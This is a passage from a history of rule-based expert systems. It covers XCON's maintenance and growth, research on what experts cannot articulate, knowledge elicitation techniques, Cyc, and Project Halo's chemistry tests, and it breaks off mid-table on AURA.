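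The new version could do more than the old one with about 500 rules instead of 750. About 100 of the old rules checked whether R1 had finished a subtask, which turned out to be unnecessary, and OPS5 made another 50 superfluous. The rewrite added about 50 rules but eliminated another 150 or so by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying the configuration strategy. Those 150 were a fifth of the old knowledge base, and they had become surplus after little more than a year of piecemeal additions. A consistency checker like the one Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote for ONCOCIN might have found the redundant rules, but it would not have shown that ten separate rules were special cases of a principle nobody had yet stated.

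McDermott thought rewriting R1 was hard to avoid, because experts reveal their knowledge a piece at a time. Engineers have to add it the same way, and they can't see how to organise it until afterwards. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

He also observed that R1 remained easy to extend, and work done in the second half of 1980 supports this. Some customers ordered many nearly identical systems and wanted them configured in their own way. Carnegie Mellon added about 100 rules that fired when a customer's guideline applied, changed the relevant part of working memory and let the standard rules continue. The guidelines overrode the standard configuration without changing it. Another 100 rules arranged the cabinets on the customer's floor, because R1 needed the layout to calculate cable lengths.

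By December 1980 R1 had about 850 rules, 350 more than in June. Only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 were for the second pass, the customers' guidelines and the floor plans. Even if R1 had made no mistakes, its knowledge base would have grown by half in six months because people wanted it to do more.

### The people who kept it running

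Digital formed a group of 12 people to take over R1, and all of them were in place by December 1980. Besides the manager, three collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on getting information to and from the program's users. Getting R1 ready for use had taken less than one person-year, apart from some of the work on component data. Two of the group's members extended R1 to a second model, the VAX-11/750, so the work went beyond repairing errors. Still, in the group's first year Digital assigned at least five times as much labour to the rules as it had taken to write them.

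The five people who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in. The whole handover took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, according to *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, a Digital employee. By then there were about 1,000 rules. Most of the group were engineers with no background in artificial intelligence. When Carnegie Mellon delivered XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff put together orders, XCON's maintainers had no time to look after it as well, so Digital had to train more people. It then set up a permanent training programme, consisting of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit considers maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system.

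Other organisations had trouble at the same stage. Only about a third of the expert systems first reported as successes were still in use a decade later. In 1995, Gill found that the most important causes included the loss of developers, resistance from users, shifting priorities and difficulty moving from development to maintenance. Poor technical or economic performance was not the main reason.

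XCON survived this stage and kept growing. The figures for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which cites "R1 Revisited", a 1984 article by Judith Bachant of Digital and McDermott. *The Rule-Based Fortune* is an unsigned retelling, but Polit's article, which began as a 1983 talk, gives a total of 2,500 rules, between those two figures. The count for 1987 comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

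| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple VAX-11/780 orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special situations added, ready for testing |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Second pass, customers' guidelines, floor plans, VAX-11/750 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Two more models, including the first PDP-11 |
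| November 1983 | about 3,300 | All Digital systems sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The number of component descriptions grew faster, from 420 in 1979 to about 5,500 in November 1983. By then XCON had processed tens of thousands of orders. According to KubeDojo, wrong and missing rules had become rare, but missing descriptions and product changes still caused problems. Former technical editors now reviewed XCON's output and reported its errors, so Digital still depended on people who could configure a computer themselves.

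Changing half of 6,200 rules each year means changing about 60 a week. If every rule had been equally likely to change each year, about one in eight would have remained untouched after three years. The changes were probably concentrated in the rules for products that changed often, and anyone who had learned those rules would soon have had to learn them again.

Digital evidently thought the work was worth paying for. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credits XCON with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95% to 98% and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The source is teaching material and does not explain how the savings were estimated or whether they allow for the cost of maintenance. If the estimate is even roughly right, the savings were far greater than the salaries of a dozen people, although the group may have grown considerably since 1980. By 1989, when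 Digital's specialists looked back on ten years of work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, XCON was part of a set of configuration systems.

### RIME

Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming harder to change. Users would not have noticed the difficulty, since the configurations they received were as good as before. To address it, Digital was writing a successor, XCON-in-RIME, in a new rule language called RIME.

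Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance of XCON a nightmare. They say a major difficulty with large rule-based systems is that the rules usually do not specify their function or role. An engineer reading PUT-UB-MODULE-6, for example, can see when the rule applies and what it does, but not whether it is the normal case or an exception to another rule for placing modules. Only its first condition, which names the subtask, assigns it to a group. OPS treated that condition like any other and imposed no organisation on the rules. A later XCON rule, which a University of Auckland text translates from a language developed from OPS5, uses its first condition in the same way. The condition is that the current step involves mounting options in containers, and a comment explains that it marks off a group of rules.

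RIME came with a method for designing programs as well as a language. Bachant (1988) presents it as groundwork for a tool that could one day acquire configuration knowledge automatically. In the meantime, it was meant to help human knowledge engineers design and develop an expert system. According to Bachant, such a tool was not yet feasible because Digital understood the configuration task well enough to run XCON every day, but not well enough to specify what the tool should ask an expert. This was about ten years after McDermott's first visit, so a company can evidently maintain thousands of working rules without a full account of what they do together.

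*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* evaluates the new system's potential for easier maintenance. Digital had not finished writing the system, so the paper could not assess how it would hold up under what had made XCON hard to maintain: years of changes by many people under pressure from new products. One of the paper's three authors, Bachant, had also worked on RIME. XCON's history is another reason for caution, because the 500 rules of June 1980 were also a clean rewrite by people who understood the task better than before, and Digital needed another rewrite seven years later.

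Yen and colleagues tried a similar remedy in their own rule language, CLASP. The action of a CLASP rule only names an operation, such as displaying a car's status when the driver's door opens. Separate methods carry out the operation, one checking the tyre pressure and another the brake fluid. Each operation specifies how to choose among its methods, such as taking the most specific one or using all that apply. OPS had a preference for the more specific rule built into its inference engine, and anyone reading the rules had to remember it. CLASP makes that choice visible and lets an engineer change it for one operation at a time. Yen and colleagues demonstrate the benefits on a simple example, so it is unclear how much CLASP would have helped with 6,200 rules.

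### One telescope

XCON may be an extreme case, because Digital constantly brought out new hardware. The Hubble Space Telescope is a useful comparison because there was only one of it. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, discuss Transformation, a rule-based system that converted astronomers' descriptions of the observations they wanted into the detailed parameters needed for planning and scheduling. They count it among the very few rule-based expert systems to have reached operational use. It was in daily operation in May 1987, almost three years before the telescope's launch, and maintaining its rules was already the subject of a technical paper.

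Rules based on legislation also need frequent revision, but changes in the law are published, so an engineer can compare the new text with the existing rules. Digital's engineers could look up the properties of a new disk drive once someone had collected them. But they often had no document explaining how the drive affected the placement of everything else in the cabinet, and had to wait for an expert to notice a faulty diagram.

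## What experts could not say, 1977 to the present

The configuration experts at Digital supplied most of their detailed knowledge only when they saw a faulty diagram, and the physicians Clancey questioned often could not explain rules they followed. Builders of expert systems tended to put all such trouble down to tacit knowledge, which made the term cover too much. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody can represent at all. The same passage then explains that experts can put it into words when someone asks about it explicitly, or when they are busy with that part of their work. Three different claims are involved:

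- Experts cannot state some of what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how.
- Experts give reasons that are not the real causes of their decisions.
- Experts could state the knowledge, but nobody has asked them in a way that brings it to mind.

All three can be true of different parts of one person's skill, but each needs a different remedy. Better questions help only with knowledge that the expert can state. A false reason goes unnoticed because the expert gives it fluently and the engineer writes it down, so someone has to compare the stated rule with what the expert does. Knowledge that nobody can state has to come from the expert's behaviour or from training.

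### Plausible reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

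In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (in this case Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, but left a description of a baby's messy crib out of some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why" questions from a general theory of what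 is likely to matter, so their answers are right when the real cause is also a plausible one.

The participants were shoppers and students making inconsequential choices, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would matter were no more accurate. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a specialist's reasons are false. But they suggest that a second specialist's agreement only weakly confirms a rule, because both may hold the same theory of what ought to matter.

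Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how someone asks for it. People can report what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory, but if they are asked later, they have to recall or infer the answer. Participants could not have answered many of the questions Nisbett and Wilson relied on from memory. Someone who took more electric shocks than average in an experiment cannot remember why, because they never compared themselves with the other participants.

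Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted cards and gave a reason each time. The reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. This is strong evidence for tasks of that kind, but the participants were testing rules they could already put into words, which is not how a pathologist recognises a tumour. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that such skills are harder to report. As people repeat a task, the intermediate steps become automatic and no longer pass through attention, so an expert may have less to report than an advanced student. In one study of word pairs, people who practised for ten extra rounds after learning the list were less likely to report the linking words that others had used.

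The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to report these things correctly. The practical advice for a knowledge engineer is to ask about a case while the expert is working on it, and to treat the expert's general account of how they decide as a guess that needs checking.

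### Control without explanation

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested whether people can acquire a skill without being able to explain it. One of their tasks was to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, the participant chose a workforce of 100 to 1,200 and saw how much sugar the factory produced, with the aim of keeping production at a target level. The program used a simple equation:

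output = 2 × workers − previous output

Here output is in thousands of tons and workers are in hundreds, and the program kept the result between 1 and 12. If the factory had just made 5,000 tons and the participant hired 800 workers, it would next make 11,000 tons (2 × 8 − 5 = 11). On two thirds of the turns, the program randomly added or subtracted 1,000 tons. The same workforce could therefore produce very different amounts, depending on the previous turn's output.

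Practice made people better at controlling such systems, but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not their control. Those who controlled the factory best tended to give worse answers. Many psychologists took this as evidence for two kinds of learning, one of which produces no knowledge that people can report.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation for the last of these findings. A participant who reaches 9,000 tons and keeps hiring about 900 workers sees only a few different situations, while one who overshoots and undershoots sees many more. The questions covered the whole range of situations. Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for 60 turns with a target of 9,000 tons, and counted the different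 situations each student met. As predicted, better controllers had met fewer situations, and students who had met more answered more questions correctly. The average score was 5 out of 12, compared with at most 3 from guessing.

This does not show that people can explain everything they have learned, because practice still improved control without improving the answers. But it does identify a problem that anyone interviewing experts may face. A skilled grower's fields rarely dry out, so a grower asked what to do with a parched crop has to infer an answer about a situation their skill has prevented, and that answer may be no more reliable than a novice's.

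### Steps left out

The educational psychologists Richard Clark and David Feldon and their colleagues studied how much experts leave out when they describe a procedure to a learner. In studies of surgeons, they interviewed several specialists in detail, combined the results into one full procedure, and compared it with what individual surgeons said when they taught or described the operation unaided. They estimated that surgeons left out up to about 70% of the procedure, omitting decisions more often than physical actions.

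Surgeons supplied the full procedure when someone questioned them more thoroughly, so the missing steps were ones that experts could state, although this figure is often cited as evidence of tacit knowledge. The method cannot count steps that no surgeon mentioned in any interview, so it does not measure how much remained unsaid.

Some practitioners denied that experts were inarticulate. D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on the experience of Expertech, a British company whose customers had used its software to build about 2,000 knowledge bases by the late 1980s. According to D'Agapeyeff, a confident and willing expert "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". The engineer has to keep prompting, preferably with a case at hand, and the best prompt is a working program that makes a mistake. An expert faced with a new combination of circumstances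 could state, without apparent thought, a rule with factors the engineer had never heard of.

These rules were often blunter than the official ones. British law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, but an expert at a bank would treat one worth £5,200 the same way, because the bank had safeguards up to £5,000 anyway. D'Agapeyeff was selling these tools and admits that the evidence is mainly anecdotal. The applications dealt mostly with loans, regulations and equipment faults, where people discuss their decisions with colleagues, so the evidence may not apply to skills of perception or movement.

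D'Agapeyeff adds that a project will probably fail if managers have forced the expert to take part. Vlaanderen explains that experts might hold back because companies often wanted a program to replace them, at least in part, whereas specialists in university projects shared the credit and then returned to their jobs.

### What the techniques ask of an expert

By the mid-1980s, knowledge engineers could choose from a range of techniques, many of them borrowed from psychology:

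- In an **interview**, the expert describes the work, either freely or in answer to prepared questions. This means generalising from memory, which Ericsson and Simon consider a poor source.
- In **thinking aloud**, the expert works on a case and says whatever comes to mind. The engineer later looks for rules in the transcript. Steps that have become automatic are missing from it.
- In **card sorting**, the expert puts cards with the names of, say, rocks or faults into piles, explains what each pile has in common, and then sorts them again on a different basis. This reveals the distinctions an expert makes, but not what the expert does about them.
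- In the **critical decision method**, which Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989, the expert recounts one difficult incident. The interviewer then goes back through it, asking what the expert noticed at each decision and what would have led to a different choice. The questions concern a real event, but the expert may remember it badly.

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to study how people see those around them. To fill one in, an expert compares three examples at a time and says how two of them are alike and different from the third. Each answer becomes a scale, and the expert rates all the examples on it.

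Suppose an engineer wants to know when a wheat grower cancels irrigation because of rain. The engineer writes five past days on cards and asks the grower to compare days 1, 2 and 3. The grower says that on days 1 and 2 it was already raining in the next district, but on day 3 rain was only forecast. The engineer records this contrast as a scale. Further comparisons produce two more scales, and the engineer adds a fourth for whether the grower cancelled irrigation.

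| Scale (1 to 5) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already raining nearby (1) to only forecast (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Crop can wait (1) to crop is flowering (5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Topsoil damp (1) to dry (5) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Held off (1) to watered in full (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The engineer can compare each scale with the decision by adding up the differences between them across the five days. The total is 4 for rain nearby, 7 for the stage of the crop and 10 for the soil. The grower's decisions therefore follow the rain in the next district most closely, which suggests a rule the grower might never have volunteered. Days 4 and 5 are almost identical on the first three scales, but the grower watered on one and held off on the other. When the engineer asks what else was different, the grower remembers that the year's water allowance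 had nearly run out by day 5, so the engineer adds a fifth scale for it. Five days are far too few to establish a rule, and the grid contains only examples that someone thought to include, but the engineer can use it to find precise questions to ask.

The arithmetic is easy to automate, and John Boose of Boeing and others wrote programs that interviewed experts in this way. AAAI's *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986) lists 42 papers from a meeting in Banff, Canada, where two series of talks covered software that interviews experts.

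Fewer researchers tried to find out which technique worked best. In *The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology* (1987), Robert Hoffman compared techniques by the number of new, informative statements they produced per minute of total effort, including preparation and analysis. Unstructured interviews produced the fewest. Structured interviews and artificial tasks, such as solving a case with some of the information missing, produced several times as many.

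Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues ran a series of experiments on classification tasks such as identifying rocks, ending with *The Efficacy of Knowledge Elicitation Techniques* (1990). They compared interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and laddering. In laddering, the engineer asks the expert for ever more general or more specific categories. Thinking aloud was inefficient because the transcripts took a long time to analyse and contained relatively few rules. Card sorting and laddering compared well with interviews and took less time.

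Thinking aloud thus has the best theoretical support but one of the poorest yields. Both can be true because Ericsson and Simon examined whether a report is true, while the comparisons measured how much it contains. Counting statements gives a remark about an obvious case the same weight as a rule that prevents a disaster, and it includes plausible but false reasons. The comparisons also used classification tasks, which suit card sorting, so the ranking might change for a task like flying or surgery.

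### Knowledge that no single expert has

All these techniques assume that the knowledge is in the expert's head. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork among builders of expert systems in 1986 and described their assumptions in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers thought of knowledge as explicit, orderly and accessible through introspection. They saw interviewing as a tedious step before the real work of programming, and they rarely watched experts at work. Forsythe argued that they overlooked what people do without describing it and what they know only as members of a group. She closely observed a few laboratories, so her evidence shows how such assumptions shaped a system's contents, but not how common they were.

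The sociologist Harry Collins had found a clear case of shared skill in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using only published instructions. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. The builders did not always know which details mattered, so they could not have listed them for an interviewer, but visitors picked them up. A knowledge engineer who interviewed the best builder for an hour might have recorded an accurate account that was not enough to build a working laser.

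Gaines argues in *Social and Cognitive Processes in Knowledge Acquisition* that a knowledge base extracted once will soon be out of date, because experts keep learning from their clients' problems and from colleagues, journals and training. If a company passes the routine cases to a program, experts also no longer see how those cases turn out. Gaines therefore recommends that the program record its cases for experts to review and refer cases outside its range to a person.

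In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, but experts respond to whole situations on the basis of thousands of earlier ones. They thought that when an engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert goes back to the ones beginners learn, and a program that follows those rules will stay below the expert's level.

One reply is that a program need not work the way an expert does. MYCIN followed rules and still prescribed about as well as specialists. Herbert Simon answered that intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, which a program can store like any other knowledge. D'Agapeyeff's experts are also a counterexample, because they produced many rules that no textbook contained. But MYCIN succeeded in a narrow field where the facts came in words and numbers, and even if Simon was right, experts may be unable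 to describe the patterns they recognize. The irrigation policy learned from simulated seasons, which is closer to how the Dreyfuses thought people become experts. A grower who then adds a line about rain is giving that policy the kind of rule a beginner follows.

### Experts who disagree

Even when experts can state what they know, they may disagree. The judges of MYCIN's advice, for example, split evenly over adding a second drug to penicillin. Averaging such advice would be useless, since neither group recommended half a dose of the second drug.

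Early projects often avoided the problem by working with a single expert, but D'Agapeyeff reports that even individuals hold contradictory rules of thumb. They may not notice the contradiction until both rules apply to the same case, and they then resolve it by adding an exception or a priority rule. In an informal experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. They found they could agree on draft knowledge bases once they discussed specific rules. This differs from the experience with MYCIN, perhaps because the meningitis cases were chosen for their difficulty. The drafts were far from complete, and nobody tested them on patients.

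Gaines thinks full agreement among experts is unlikely, and also undesirable because competing interpretations help a field advance. A knowledge base should keep the conflicting rules and present the minority view as a dissenting opinion, which also warns users that they are near the limits of what is known. Choosing the most eminent expert is also unreliable. Difficult cases go to people with established reputations, who learn from them and become more eminent still, so a small chance difference between experts can grow into a large one.

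The same problem arises when several people edit one learned policy. If two growers disagree about irrigating during flowering, the later edit may cancel the earlier one. Unless the record includes who made each edit and why, a third person will see a single rule and no sign of the disagreement.

### Language models and paired interviews in 2026

A language model can look for experts' knowledge in records of what they did, without asking them anything. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tests this on mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil had just made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's, and asked it to write down the steps experts follow. They compared the result with a three-step procedure that an earlier project had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

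In the main experiment, 456 people with no experience tutoring mathematics read one set of steps, or none, and then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average difference between an expert's score and the novice's for the same conversation.

| Guidance the novices read | Novices | Expert's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
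| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations, in any number | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from the conversations closed the gap and scored significantly higher than the interview-based steps. But about four fifths of that advantage came from scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's list began with acknowledging the pupil's effort and ended with encouragement, whereas the interview-based procedure included encouragement only as one of many options. In a related test, GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, and general tips from a college's tutoring website earned about the same overall score as the steps drawn from the experts. The experts'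 steps scored higher on usefulness but no higher on caring.

In that test, replies based on the extracted steps also scored higher than the experts' own replies. This would be strange if the scores measured only expertise, so they probably also reward a warm and explicit style. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's fairly well overall (rank correlation 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study is good evidence that a model can turn records of expert behaviour into advice that novices can follow. It is weaker evidence that the advice contains what the experts could not say, because a tutor asked about tone could presumably have recommended praising effort. The method also needs a capable model. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, the extracted steps did worse than the interview-based ones.

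Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, return to the interview to record experts' reasoning, which they want to use as training data for language models. They pair an expert with a questioner who knows the field well enough to follow but not well enough to share the expert's assumptions. The questioner's strongest technique is to change a condition the expert has taken for granted and ask whether the conclusion still holds. For example, if a grower says not to water today because it will rain tomorrow, the questioner might ask whether that would still be true if the crop were flowering.

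They tested this on judgments about fiction, mainly detective stories. Xu was the expert and Zou the questioner, so the evidence comes from one pair, who had also invented the method. Xu first worked alone, writing out the reasoning behind 20 judgments, and then discussed the same topics aloud with Zou. Three language models rated the edited transcripts and the written versions from 1 to 5 without being told which was which. For naturalness, the dialogues averaged 4.80 and the written versions 1.30. However, the rating scale defined naturalness as traces of hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, which people normally remove when they write.

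The dialogues scored 2.85 and the written versions 2.88 on the measure closest to tacit knowledge, which was how far the text stated premises that experts usually take for granted. Zou and Xu suggest that the raters may have credited technical terms that only hinted at a premise, or that Xu was unusually explicit when writing alone. They also note that Zou had no special training in asking about unstated conditions, and the transcripts contained few such questions.

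## Brittleness and the attempt to cure it with more knowledge, 1984 to 2010

If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of water so quickly that the patient would probably die first. MYCIN had rules for matching drugs to bacteria but none for keeping the patient alive in the meantime, and its recommendation looked just like its sound advice on meningitis.

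This is brittleness, a failure that occurs outside the system's range and without warning. An ordinary error happens inside the range, as when R1 drew a faulty diagram because someone had entered a component's description incorrectly. A rule can also go out of date. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes Darn, a Xerox prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit. During a three-month break in the project, Xerox replaced the unit with one that technicians could repair by swapping a single circuit board, which left Darn's knowledge of the old disk as good as before but no longer needed.

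Regression cases can catch ordinary errors, and engineers know to look for outdated rules when a product changes. Brittleness is harder to find because the people who choose the test cases usually have the same range of situations in mind as the people who wrote the rules.

Bobrow and colleagues point out that the explicit rules in systems like MYCIN often do not specify their own limits. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs, but it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment helps. It therefore could not determine that a rule about killing bacteria was insufficient for a particular patient. They advise engineers to work out with the expert when each part of the knowledge stops applying.

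### Lenat's diagnosis

Douglas Lenat thought the trouble lay in what specialist programs lacked. In 1984 he began building Cyc, a knowledge base of everyday facts, at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, set out the reasoning, which has five main steps:

1. When people's specialised knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge. Someone with no medical training knows that a person losing a lot of water needs to drink.
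2. Expert systems have no general knowledge to fall back on, so they fail as soon as a case leaves their field.
3. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know. A program with a large knowledge base would likewise be easier to add to, because an engineer could copy a similar entry and change the details.
4. Programs that learn or read text cannot acquire general knowledge on a large scale without already having a good deal of it.
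5. People must therefore write down the first large body of it by hand. This would relieve both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The third step relied partly on analogy. Suppose Cyc contains an analogy between medicine and warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it has a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within but no matching medical rule, it can suggest one and make most of the substitutions itself. A person then has less to type, but still has to decide whether the suggested rule is medically sound.

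The plan also assumed that the amount of common knowledge was manageable. In 1985, encoding an average encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. They estimated that lightly trained staff, each encoding a paragraph a day, could encode a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles in about 150 person-years. They also planned to connect Cyc to expert systems and measure how much their performance improved, which would have tested the diagnosis directly.

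### What Cyc contained

By 1995 Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years. According to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), the project's staff had entered about a million assertions by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts. That is roughly 45 assertions per person per working day. Typical assertions are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. By the company's own account, Cyc had tens of millions of rules after 35 years (Cyc, 2021).

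These counts do not show whether the need for new entries ever levelled off. Lenat considered the exact number unimportant, because one general assertion can replace many specific ones. For example, Cyc listed about a thousand occupations. One assertion that most occupations are unrelated saved its builders from writing a million others, such as that surgeons are rarely masons.

Most everyday assertions have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, yet in the dark you can't see their noses, and during heart surgery you can see a heart. Cyc's builders first put all assertions into one common pool, but later placed each in one or more contexts, which are sets of assertions that share assumptions. The assertion about noses belongs in a context that assumes adequate light and people who can see. To use it in another context, Cyc must attach any of these assumptions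 that the other context does not share. In total darkness, the assumption of light fails, so the assertion does not conflict with "you cannot see anything".

A microtheory is a small model of one subject, such as time, in its own context. Cyc had several for time, and these could disagree with one another as long as each covered its own common cases. This let dozens of people add knowledge without first agreeing on one theory that covered everything. Cyc's builders also gave up numerical certainty factors in most cases, because people adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc instead treated an assertion as true by default, stored statements such as "A is less likely than B", and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion.

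Bobrow and colleagues found that many rules lacked stated limits. Contexts provide those limits for an assertion, but someone still has to think of them. If that person forgets an assumption, the rule is as brittle as before.

The defenders base their case partly on sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to see that "they" means the police. Lenat argued that word statistics could not settle such questions, so somebody had to supply the knowledge first. He also reported working prototypes, including one that checked databases for absurdities, such as employees hired before they were born. In 2021 the company argued that machine learning needs large amounts of data, finds correlations instead of causes and cannot explain its results.

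Language models have since undermined the fourth step of the diagnosis. They routinely resolve such pronouns after learning from text, without a hand-built base of common sense. But their success also gives some support to the first two steps, because a model with broad knowledge can supply the fact that a cholera patient needs fluids. Lenat may have been right that narrow programs needed broader knowledge but wrong that people had to write it down.

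### Three teams and a chemistry exam

Project Halo provided one of the few independent tests of Cyc. Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started the project in 2002 with the long-term aim of building a program that could answer questions across the sciences. In the six-month pilot, three teams encoded the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, which covered part of the syllabus for the Advanced Placement (AP) exam that American high school students take for college credit. One team was from Cycorp, which by then ran Cyc, and another was from the German company Ontoprise. The third was from SRI International, a research institute in California, working with Boeing and the University of Texas.

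The teams had four months to write their knowledge bases. Vulcan then locked the systems away and released 100 new questions, which the teams translated into their formal languages. A committee checked that the translations did not add or omit anything that would help. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and, separately, the explanations.

*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the systems answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly. This was comparable to a score of 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the average pupil's 2.82. Encoding cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team.

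Cycorp's system had a knowledge base about a hundred times as large as the others, but it scored slightly lower overall. On multiple-choice questions it scored just over 50%, while each rival scored about 70%. Part of the gap arose because it worked by eliminating wrong options and earned nothing when more than one option remained. It did slightly better than the others on questions needing detailed answers. The last part of the exam should have favoured Cyc because it went somewhat beyond the syllabus and called for a little common sense, but SRI clearly did better there. Four months was a short time, and chemistry calculations are a poor test of whether general knowledge prevents brittleness, but the extra knowledge produced no measurable benefit.

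The project's members had drawn up a classification of failures in advance and traced every lost mark. They identified three broad problems:

- **Modelling:** engineers had encoded something incorrectly, overlooked an assumption chemists make, or chosen the wrong level of detail. SRI had used four chemists from the start and seemed to benefit.
- **Explanation:** the systems often buried the relevant chemistry in trivial steps. Some of Cycorp's explanations ran to more than 16 pages.
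- **Speed and reuse:** richer languages made reasoning slower, and it was hard to predict by how much. Cycorp's system took more than 12 hours to complete the exam, and Ontoprise's took two.

All three systems failed badly on a question about phenol, a very weak acid, at a concentration of 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. The question asks for the pH and whether the value is acceptable. Chemists usually estimate the concentration of hydrogen ions in a weak acid with this shortcut, where K is the strength of the acid and C its concentration:

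[H⁺] = √(K × C) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This gives a pH of 7.4, which is alkaline and therefore impossible for an acid in water. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water, which normally make no difference but here make up most of the total. Including them means adding 10⁻¹⁴ under the square root, which gives a pH of about 6.97.

The phenol question is a small example of brittleness, because the shortcut is correct within its range but doesn't indicate where that range ends. All three systems also failed another question, about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They had the relevant facts but no method for comparing them, so adding facts would not have helped.

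### Scientists write the rules themselves

The next phase of Project Halo, from 2004, was meant to remove the knowledge engineer from most of the work. SRI and its partners built AURA, a program that let physicists, chemists and biologists enter textbook knowledge themselves. A biologist marked a paragraph about cells, and AURA suggested existing concepts to start from. The biologist then drew a diagram linking "cell" to "ribosome" by the relation "has part", and AURA translated it into logic. Marking the nucleus as decisive created the rule that any cell with a nucleus is a eukaryotic cell. The list of relations was fixed, so anyone who needed a new one had to ask the engineers.

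Gunning and colleagues first tested knowledge bases written by three experts, one in each subject, who had worked with the developers for many months. The experts had one set of questions while they wrote, and AP teachers later prepared new questions.

| Subject | Textbook pages | Correct on questions known in advance | Correct on all new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
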